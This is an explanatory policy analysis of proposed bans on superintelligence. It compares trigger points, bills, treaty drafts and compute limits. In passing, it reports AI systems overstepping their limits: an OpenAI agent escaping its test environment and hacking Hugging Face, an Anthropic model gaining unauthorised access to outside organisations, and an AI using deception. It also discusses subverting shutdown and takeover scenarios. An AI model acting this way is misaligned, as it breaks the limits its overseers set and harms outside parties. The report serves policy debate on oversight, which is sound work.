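# Should a ban on superintelligence take effect earlier? Effectiveness, public support and economic cost

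## What would a ban on superintelligence forbid, and where could it start?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built it yet, but many of the leading AI companies say they intend to, and a growing number of scientists, politicians and campaigners want the law to stop them. These critics largely agree on what they want to prevent, but disagree on whether a ban should take effect at superintelligence itself or earlier, such as at AI that can do the work of AI researchers. An early ban restricts systems that people already use or expect to use soon, while waiting risks a ban that comes into force too late for anyone to act on it.

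### The 2025 statement

The best-known proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the release that day. The signers call for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists reach a broad consensus that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter described them as the broadest group ever to sign a letter on AI safety.

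Both conditions have to hold before the prohibition ends. Researchers would have to agree, before a superintelligence is built, that developers will build it safely. The public would also have to support it, so a superintelligence that every expert trusted would stay illegal if most people did not want it. It is unclear from the sentence who would certify a scientific consensus, how broad it must be, or whether the public buy-in must come from one country or the whole world.

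People have read these conditions in opposite ways. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, FLI's press release (Hardin, 2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signer, who says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, thought the conditions were the worst part. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, reprints an exchange in which Ball claims that he would have kept quiet about a plain "never". Ball was worried about "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it.

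FLI also published two definitions of superintelligence. The paragraph that introduces the statement defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release defines it as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". A system that beat every human at two thirds of cognitive tasks and lost at the rest would be superintelligent only under the second definition. So even a ban that starts at superintelligence "itself" could start at different points, depending on the definition.

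### Target and trigger

A ban's target is what it is meant to stop anyone from ever building. Its trigger is the condition that makes it apply, which can be a capability, an activity or an amount of computing. For example, drink-driving laws are meant to prevent crashes, but they apply once a driver exceeds a blood-alcohol limit, which police can measure before anyone gets hurt. The limit also catches drivers who would have got home safely.

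The FLI statement calls for a ban on superintelligence but does not specify what would trigger it. Mowshowitz reads it as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence. He added that the statement's loudest opponents did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own view a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development during that time. Another signer could take the same statement to mean a halt to large training runs next month.

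Ball complained that this vagueness hides the cost, and that any concrete version "would not feel nice to sign". Max Tegmark, FLI's president, answered that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Tegmark's comparison holds for a petition, but a statute on superintelligence would have to specify what triggers the ban, just as a statute on child labour has to specify an age.

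### Six places to start

Some of the candidates depend on the terms *agent* and *automated AI research*. An agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a programming environment or a web browser. Automated AI research is the use of agents to design, test and train other AI systems.

*Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) may follow, in which AI helps build more capable AI, which then does the same, with shrinking human involvement. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* traces the idea to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who in 1964 predicted an "intelligence explosion" once someone built the first smarter-than-human machine. An explosion is uncertain because each generation of AI researchers may work faster than the one before, but each further improvement may also be harder to find or have to wait for computing power. According to the same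 report, some observers of today's tools see the first stage of Good's loop, while others see fairly mundane software inside a process that people run.

A *compute threshold* is a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, for example 10^25, above which a rule applies. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach 10^25 in a million seconds, or about twelve days, if they ran at full speed. The threshold appeals to regulators mainly because a developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts. But that number is a poor guide to what the model can do.

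With these terms in hand, the possible triggers run roughly from the latest to the earliest:

1. Superintelligence itself. A former UK Defence Secretary, writing for the defence think tank RUSI in June 2026, wants Britain to prohibit its development on British soil and then gather other states behind a global prohibition.
2. AI that matches human experts, which many people call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues for closing the gates to AGI as well as to superintelligence. A bill by two members of the US Congress also draws its line about here, though under the other name: for Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, "superintelligence" begins with systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks.
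3. Automated AI research or RSI. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, asks governments to press companies to limit RSI immediately, until research has made it safe.
4. Named dangerous abilities. The new federal agency that Sanders and Casar propose would supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.
5. A compute threshold. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on treaty work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a draft that bans large-scale training.
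6. Anything stronger than today's models. FLI's open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes that letter beside the 2025 statement. A rule of this type is a *freeze*: it stops more capable systems and leaves existing ones in use.

The order is only approximate, because a legislature can set a compute threshold at any level, and AI may gain a dangerous ability before or after it takes over AI research. Legislators can also choose more than one starting point. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, dated 3 September 2026, describes legislation that combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI until a regulator has written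 safety rules.

Organisations also change which option on the list they support. FLI asked for a freeze in 2023. In March 2025 its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, wanted to stop at AGI. The institute's statement that October named only superintelligence, and in September 2026 its policy director, Mark Brakel, asked for limits on RSI. Two AI companies have also discussed slowing down. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wants laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their own successors. OpenAI has asked whether the whole field should slow down as systems get closer to RSI.

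### What AI has reached by late 2026

Leading models are already well past the earliest thresholds at which a ban could start. They have been far stronger than GPT-4 for years, and outside estimates put GPT-4's own training above 10^25 operations. A ban triggered at GPT-4's capability or at 10^25 operations would cover every leading model today.

The position is less clear on dangerous abilities. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its systems. Critical is the most dangerous rating in the company's own framework, as Bilge (2026) notes in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a ban applies when a company cannot rule out such an ability, or only once the ability has been shown to exist.

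Whether AI has matched human experts depends a good deal on who defines the match. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, the day of the Sanders–Casar announcement, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the model might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI's measurements of its research staff's work suggest that AI's abilities are more uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents complete an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeed at 79% of training-run monitoring tasks but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. It also reports OpenAI's view that humans remain central to AI development.

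Automated AI research has changed the most in the last few months. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic, with access to internal performance data, staffing figures and about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with some 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

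Anthropic's safety policy contains a trigger of this type. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. Overall capabilities must be improving, or look set to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs. In the filing for its public share offering, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

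None of this yet amounts to AI that can replace the researchers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define a superhuman AI researcher as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it and dismiss all its human researchers than keep the world's best human team and have no AI. They expect this in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also points out that recursive self-improvement (RSI) has no single starting moment, so any law that takes effect when it begins has to set a threshold within a gradual process.

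### The dilemma

Supporters of an early trigger argue that a ban must take effect while people can still obey it. If automated researchers can build better automated researchers, the step from them to superintelligence may be short; Mowshowitz expects it to follow quickly. Courts, inspectors and diplomats do not work at that speed. He also distinguishes the arrival of any given capability from the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. That point could pass before anyone agrees that superintelligence exists. Research findings are also hard to take back. If Anyone Builds It's *Why a research ban?* traces the boom in language models to a single 2017 paper. If another such advance let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, the controls needed to prevent superintelligence would become far more intrusive and would fail sooner. On this argument,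 waiting to impose a ban does not spare people heavy restrictions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) that delaying superintelligence gives society longer to prepare and to solve the problems it brings.

Those who want the ban to start at superintelligence reply that a ban protects nobody until legislatures pass it and rival states accept it. Superintelligence is the only starting point where that looks possible. The former Defence Secretary argues at RUSI that no state gains from a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty, so all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit it. Each earlier trigger would give more people something to lose. FLI won support for its statement partly by promising that AI tools for health, energy and education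 would keep improving, and a freeze or a low compute threshold would put that promise in doubt. Overreach can also do lasting damage. Mowshowitz believes that opponents have used the 2023 pause letter for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI. An early trigger might also forbid work needed for safety. Fortune (2026) reports that some researchers hope self-improving AI will find new ways to make AI systems follow human intentions, a problem that must be solved before the scientific condition in FLI's statement can be met.

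## Would a ban that starts at superintelligence come too late?

If a ban starts at superintelligence, a regulator has to notice that a project is about to reach it, decide that the law applies and stop the work before the system exists. Supporters of an earlier trigger doubt that this is possible, because even the developers may not know which discovery or training run is the last one before superintelligence.

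### Which advance will be the last?

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a treaty that would forbid states from developing superintelligence or permitting activities that "materially advance" toward it. They justify the second prohibition in Article I on the grounds that nobody knows when further progress would produce superintelligence. They also argue against waiting to pause later, because AI researchers cannot reliably predict when a system will gain a dangerous ability, and a government that plans to stop just short of the danger therefore does not know where to stop.

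On the companion website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject "wait and see" on the page for *Chapter 13*: "No. We don't know where the critical thresholds are." Yudkowsky had written in TIME in March 2023 that key thresholds "may not be obvious". He refused to sign that month's pause letter because he thought it asked for too little.

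A threshold here is a point where slightly more of an input produces a very different result. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the book's website, gives the example of a pile of uranium. As the pile grows, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces rises smoothly. Over a thousand generations, a population of neutrons shrinks about 23,000-fold if that average is 0.99 and grows about 21,000-fold if it is 1.01. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that something similar happened in evolution, since a human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times larger, yet only humans have been to the Moon.

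The comparisons with uranium and the brain make a sudden jump believable, but they don't tell us how likely it is. Physicists can calculate the threshold for uranium, but nobody has an equivalent formula for AI. The brain comparison is a single case. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that language or science may have been the turning point for humans but need not be one for AI, which had some of both from the start.

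The arrival date of superintelligence is uncertain in both directions. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would have been only moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. This uncertainty is a reason to stop early only if stopping too late is far worse than stopping too early. Scher and colleagues believe it is. They admit that their treaty would give up useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies it. Someone who puts the risk much lower can agree that nobody knows where the threshold is and still prefer to wait.

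Scher and colleagues also have a more practical reason for acting early. A government that acts before anyone has trained a dangerous system mainly has to watch large training runs. Once the system exists, the government also has to control who runs it and for what, which they expect to be more invasive. A trained system that can do AI research might also find more efficient algorithms that offset any limits on chips.

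### Lead time and lag

The rest of the argument is about speed. A ban that relies on a regulator to step in works only if:

lead time > detection lag + decision lag + enforcement lag

Lead time is the time between a developer meeting the trigger and someone building superintelligence. Detection lag is how long the regulator takes to find out that a developer has met the trigger. Decision lag is how long it then takes to order a stop, and enforcement lag is how long the work continues after the order.

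Suppose, for illustration, that detection takes three months, the decision six and enforcement three, or twelve in total. If the lead time is six months, superintelligence arrives when the regulator is halfway through its decision. If the lead time is three years, the regulator finishes two years early, which leaves time to lose a court case and try again. Scher and colleagues think that AI which automates AI research might produce substantially superhuman AI in "months or a few years", a range that includes both cases.

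A regulator would not know in advance which case it was in. If the two cases were equally likely, the average lead time would be 21 months, well above the twelve-month lag, but the ban would still fail half the time. Short lead times therefore matter most for planning, even if most experts expect a longer one.

When the trigger is superintelligence itself, the lead time is zero by definition, so any lag makes the regulator late. The ban could still work if people were able to shut a superintelligence down after it was built. Sanders and Casar seem to allow for this, since their proposed agency would "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". The regulator would then have a grace period to add to the lead time. Yudkowsky and Soares think there would be almost no grace period, because humanity has essentially lost once a hostile superintelligence exists.

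The illustrative lags are not obviously pessimistic. METR found only in October that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Detection took about three months even with the company's cooperation, and METR still could not be sure. Many regulators would have less access. Des Browne, a former UK Defence Secretary who wants a ban that starts at superintelligence, notes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain's AI Security Institute can evaluate companies' models only if the companies agree.

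The European Union's response to recent AI incidents shows how long regulators can take to act. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers since August. By mid-October it had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month. The office therefore took several months just to approach a formal investigation, even though the companies had disclosed the incidents themselves.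 Officials would presumably move faster if they thought superintelligence was weeks away, but they would first have to agree that it was.

Lawmakers can shorten the lags as well as move the trigger. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would not have to prove that a project is aimed at superintelligence. If the project breaks the treaty's limits without authorisation, the law presumes that it is. This might cut the decision from six months to one. Permanent inspectors in data centres might cut detection to one month as well. With the same kind of invented numbers:

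| | Total lag | Lead time of 6 months | Lead time of 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulator | 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 months | 6 months late | 24 months to spare |
| Presumption against unauthorised work | 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 months | 1 month late | 29 months to spare |
| Presumption and permanent inspectors | 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 months | 1 month to spare | 31 months to spare |

Delay also weakens any trigger based on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit that was right when the developer met the trigger would be three times too high after a twelve-month delay.

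### Definitions based on the outcome

Katalina Hernández, a lawyer, writes in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025) that she keeps seeing proposals to ban, in effect, any AI that could lead to human extinction. She objects that a rule defined only by the final outcome cannot apply until that outcome has happened, and extinction would leave nobody to enforce it.

This is plainly right about a law that waits for the catastrophe, but hardly anyone proposes one. Most definitions of this kind concern what a system *could* do. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. One half of the Sanders–Casar definition covers AI that could plan and execute humanity's disempowerment. A law that uses such a definition can apply before any harm occurs.

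A toxicologist can test small doses, but an inspector can't let a system try to overthrow humanity to find out whether it could. The regulator would have to rely on indirect tests, the company would dispute each of them, and the decision lag would grow. Hernández has therefore found a serious problem of evidence, even if the logical problem is narrower than she suggests. One commenter told her that most proposals to ban human-level AI already use limits on computing or chips. She agreed that her original claim, which she had made with advocacy campaigns in mind, was probably too broad.

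She proposes banning precursor capabilities, which come before superintelligence or lead to it, such as autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception. She would also impose strict liability, making developers responsible for harm whether or not they intended it or took care to avoid it. European law already works this way for defective products. European regulators can also fine a company for poor data security even if no one has deliberately broken in.

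Hernández worries just as much about penalties. She expects a ban to follow the EU's AI Act, which forbids companies to sell or use certain systems, such as social scoring, but lets them build the same systems internally. Companies could then treat fines as a business expense and go as far as the law allows, as multinationals do with tax. The dispute over the summer's hacking incidents partly supports her. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents, and some think its research exemption applies to the testing. For superintelligence, such an exemption would leave a very large gap, since the danger could begin inside the laboratory.

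A lawyer in Tokyo disagreed that the line must be sharp. He or she told Hernández that Japan's tax authority keeps its lines vague on purpose and punishes companies for violating the spirit of the law, so companies stay further away from the line. Hernández answered that multinationals might move their most dangerous projects to a country with looser rules. A vague rule probably deters best where one trusted authority makes the final decision, and a global ban on superintelligence would not have such an authority at first.

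### Does "development" already cover the earlier work?

Defenders of a ban at superintelligence can reply that the inequality doesn't describe their proposal, because they want to forbid *developing* superintelligence, and development begins long before anyone succeeds. The blogger tsvibt (2024), who admits to knowing "roughly nothing about policy", suggests in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* making it illegal to conspire to write such a system or to pay someone to do it. A company founded to build a nuclear bomb and blow up a city could not defend itself by saying that it was still at the planning stage. Courts also routinely judge states of mind, for example when they separate murder from self-defence.

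A law like this would also work without a regulator having to act, because most companies obey the law. A company that stops by itself doesn't have to be detected first. If Anyone Builds It estimates on its website that a ban on publishing new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. The figure is a guess, but the general point seems right. AI research needs paid staff, data centres and investors, and a company that has to hide its purpose will struggle to get them.

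A ban on attempting to build superintelligence is weak because it depends on intent. Companies that openly announce the goal are easy to prosecute, but they could make prosecution harder by describing the same project as a general scientific assistant, a loophole that tsvibt foresaw. A developer can also build superintelligence by accident. Someone who honestly expects the next model to be a slightly better programmer is not attempting to build a superintelligence, even if the model turns out to be one. Scher and colleagues worry about this case and want a treaty strong enough to stop superintelligence from being made by mistake.

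A commenter on *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* distinguishes between making it illegal in the United States to do research explicitly aimed at building human-level AI and making sure that nobody anywhere, including intelligence agencies, does research that could lead to it. The commenter's example is strong encryption software, which people sent abroad even when American export rules made that illegal.

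This reply depends on how lawmakers draft the ban. Sanders and Casar's proposal would cover some preparatory work. Its definition includes systems that someone "can easily" modify to reach human-level performance, and it would punish attempts to evade the ban with up to 20 years in prison. The MIRI draft goes further with its presumption about unauthorised work. But a presumption needs a limit that the developer has broken, and that limit would apply before superintelligence. A ban on "development" can therefore catch preparatory work in time, but the more reliably it does so, the more it depends on limits that apply before superintelligence.

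### What if progress is slow?

Another reply is that there may be plenty of time, and the wording of a ban cannot settle whether there is. With a lead time of three years, even the slow regulator in the example succeeds. Lawfare's review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book lists what happens before the first superhuman system among the questions they have not conclusively settled. Scher and colleagues partly concede that there may be time. They write that if the efficiency of AI training improved by exactly a factor of three every year, governments would have plenty of warning that the treaty was becoming unstable.

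They fear years when progress jumps ahead of its usual pace. By one estimate, the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed for a given ability about 7.2-fold. If that requirement usually falls threefold a year, the transformer brought nearly two years of progress in one step. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic this autumn is also some evidence against a slow path, but it falls well short of showing that superintelligence could follow within months.

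Slow progress helps only if governments use the time, and many people expect a frightening incident to make them act. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it will. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, they argue that any disaster humanity survives will probably come from a fairly weak AI, so people will draw lessons from it other than the danger of superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies might say that they urgently need a better AI to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that most research that makes viruses more dangerous continued after COVID-19, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak.

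Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010 people said the world would surely take notice if an AI tried to escape confinement. The OpenAI agent that got out and hacked Hugging Face is a fair test of that prediction. Governments reacted more than they had in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares saw a "collective shrug", but so far the EU has only requested information and perhaps opened an investigation. If governments keep responding this way, a ban could still come too late even if superintelligence develops slowly.

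### False alarms

A ban that starts earlier can also cover the wrong systems. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, note that it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. The uncertainty that makes waiting dangerous therefore also makes an earlier threshold hard to choose. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs more work to clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. Their limit on training would also have stopped DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that people have used since early 2025 without catastrophe.

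One of Hernández's commenters compares this with the American ban on assault weapons. Lawmakers wanted to reduce gun deaths without affecting hunters, so they banned guns based on features such as magazine size and, in the commenter's view, a military look. More powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. A badly chosen trigger for an AI ban could similarly stop a harmless medical model because it took a lot of computing, and miss a small model that is good at AI research. After a few such mistakes, people may stop believing the regulator when it is right, and opponents would find the ban easier to attack than the 2023 pause letter.

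Better drafting can reduce these errors, for example by exempting narrow applications, as the MIRI draft does for self-driving cars. But the damage also depends on how fast AI advances. An early ban holds back perhaps one generation of models if superintelligence is six months beyond the trigger, but several if it is three years beyond. Most of the models in those several generations would have done no harm, and public resentment of the ban would have longer to build.

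## What do the bills and treaty drafts restrict?

Politicians and campaigners have drafted several bans detailed enough to show where each would take effect. Two are bills with superintelligence in their titles, and both would apply well before anyone built it.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that it faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Two weeks earlier, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a British bill under a rule that lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. The government does not support it, according to The Next Web's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek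 ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the British text comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. The drafting may therefore matter elsewhere even if neither bill passes.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, plans a third bill, aimed at AI that improves itself. The MIRI draft agreement and Anthony Aguirre's proposals at FLI are older and rely much more on limits to computing power.

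### From "match" to "exceed"

The American definition of superintelligence seems to have changed between the announcement on 3 September and the bill on 23 September. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. Cappelletti describes the bill as covering a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also uses "exceeds". Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. So "match" was dropped, and "a broad range" probably became "most". This may have been a correction rather than a concession, because the 3 September press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders already described systems that "surpass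 human intelligence".

Suppose an AI system is tested against people on 100 cognitive tasks and wins 35, ties 25 and loses 40. It meets the "match or exceed" standard on 60 tasks, which is surely a broad range, but under "exceeds in most" only the 35 wins count, so it stays legal until it wins at least 16 more. If AI typically takes a year to get from a tie to a clear win, the first definition would apply about a year before the second. The gap could be longer, since "a broad range" need not be a majority and a court might have found 40 tasks broad enough.

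The word "match" in the 3 September summary might have covered Astra, the OpenAI model that Greg Brockman thought might qualify as AGI. If the summary had been law and a court had agreed with Brockman, Astra would have been illegal on the day of its release. OpenAI could defend itself much more easily under the wording "exceeds in most", because its agents still perform so unevenly on research tasks.

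As described, neither version specifies which humans the AI has to beat. In chess, this would have mattered more than the choice of verb. The program Belle reached the rank of master in the United States in 1983, but no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until Deep Blue in 1997. A ban on chess programs that exceed "human performance" could have taken effect in either year, or earlier if the standard were an average player.

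Even under the later wording, the permanent part of the American ban starts somewhere near human-level AI, before what most people call superintelligence. A system slightly better than people at 51 out of 100 tasks would meet the bill's definition but fall far short of the one that introduces the FLI statement.

### Definitions based on power

Both bills also define superintelligence by what it could do to governments. The American bill covers any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, however it performs on other tasks. In the 3 September summary, disempowerment included overthrowing or undermining the US government.

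ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* uses only this kind of definition. Under the bill, a system is superintelligent if it can cause serious damage to Britain's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The system doesn't have to be more intelligent than people, so the bill might ban a mediocre AI that could disable every police computer in the country. It would allow an AI that could prove great theorems but do nothing else.

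This comes closer to what supporters of a ban fear, and it avoids the argument about which humans to compare AI with. But it brings back the problem of testing for such a power safely, which ControlAI proposes to address by regulating the precursors to that power.

### Britain's precursors

ControlAI's draft divides precursors into resources, skills and "accelerants", and treats each more strictly than the last. The only resource it names is computing power, which the government would only monitor. Large suppliers would keep a register of their customers, how much computing each one gets and, as far as they know, what it is for. Any supplier that suspected a customer of breaking the law would have to report it. The draft does not set a number of operations above which training becomes illegal.

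The skills are breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Each counts only if the AI can use it without meaningful human direction. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions against "material" improvements in these skills, including filtering the training data and not rewarding the skills during training. Developers would also have to manage other abilities that are likely to carry over to these skills.

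A strict minister could use that last duty to hold back ordinary coding assistants, because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at breaking into software too. The draft limits this somewhat by requiring the burden on a developer to be proportionate to the risk. Ministers must also explain to Parliament why the precautions go no further than necessary, and review that explanation at least every six months.

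The criminal clauses are harsher. They make it an offence to intentionally work to develop superintelligence or to "facilitate" it, which includes work designed to materially improve one of the four skills. It is no defence that the work was meant to do good, followed a voluntary safety code or was a by-product of other research. A company that trained an AI to break into its clients' networks so that the clients could repair the weak points would apparently commit the same crime as one trying to build superintelligence.

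These clauses close two gaps in a ban on deliberate attempts. A developer could not escape liability by calling the project a general scientific assistant, since the prosecution could point to the skills the developer was training. A developer who built superintelligence unintentionally might also be guilty of recklessness. The court would presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved a precursor skill, though the prosecution would still have to show that a reasonable person would have stopped or taken more care.

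The draft bans outright the automation of AI research, which speeds up AI development. The definition covers AI systems that substantially carry out the work of choosing hypotheses, designing experiments, training other systems, generating training data or designing AI chips. It applies only if the AI acts with "material autonomy", meaning that the AI determines or materially influences the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage.

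The draft's definition of the four skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its definition of automated research has no such wording. A researcher might therefore keep the whole programme legal by approving experimental plans without reading them closely.

### American precursors and Khanna's plan

Accounts of the Sanders–Casar bill differ on whether it bans precursors to superintelligence or only provides for monitoring them. Roll Call reports a ban on AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan, drawing on the bill's section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The sponsors' documents of 3 September also differ. The press release extended the ban to systems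 with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", while the summary said the new agency would supervise the removal of such abilities, which suggests that a developer could fix the system and keep it.

If this were a strict ban, it would be the earliest trigger in the bill, because almost any good language model can write a convincing lie. Companies and Britain's AI Security Institute have already disclosed incidents of the kind the sponsors fear, including an AI tool that used deception to reach its goal. A duty to monitor and repair fits the rest of the bill better, since banning every model capable of deceiving people would leave little for the temporary pause to restrict.

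Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively self-improve, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement, according to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026). On 29 September the act was still only a plan, known from a summary Khanna had shared with CNBC.

The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside every leading laboratory would report directly to the agency. These auditors would shorten the detection lag described in the last section. But the reported summary includes no permanent ban on superintelligence. A company might eventually get permission to let its models improve themselves, so the act is better described as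 a licensing system that starts with a ban.

If the courts read ControlAI's approval clause generously, both Khanna's ban and the British one would allow AI to help with AI research as long as people made the decisions. An American agency could approve self-improvement one project at a time, but in Britain Parliament would have to change the law to allow it.

### Limits on computing power

The American pause applies to advanced AI systems, which the bill's summary defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. Every leading model already exceeds this threshold. The threshold would be much easier to apply than either definition of superintelligence.

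The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the American figure, under an agreement led by the United States and China. Developers could still carry out runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations if they declared them and accepted monitoring. Further training of an existing model would have a separate limit of 10^23 operations, because developers could otherwise make an old system far more capable without starting again.

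To enforce this, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Each H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would take roughly two years to reach 10^24 operations:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 years

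They would reach 10^22, where monitoring begins, in about a week. A small undeclared cluster could therefore evade the reporting rule fairly easily but would struggle to break the main limit. The drawback is that the rule would also cover many universities and ordinary businesses that own clusters of this size and have no plans to build superintelligence.

The draft also restricts research, which neither American bill seems to do directly. It would stop work that advances AI toward superintelligence, such as more efficient training methods, and work that would make the agreement harder to verify, such as ways to train one model across many scattered computers. Without these restrictions, the compute limit would weaken over time. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, then after four years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what once took 81 times as many,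 or about 8 × 10^25, which is well above the American threshold.

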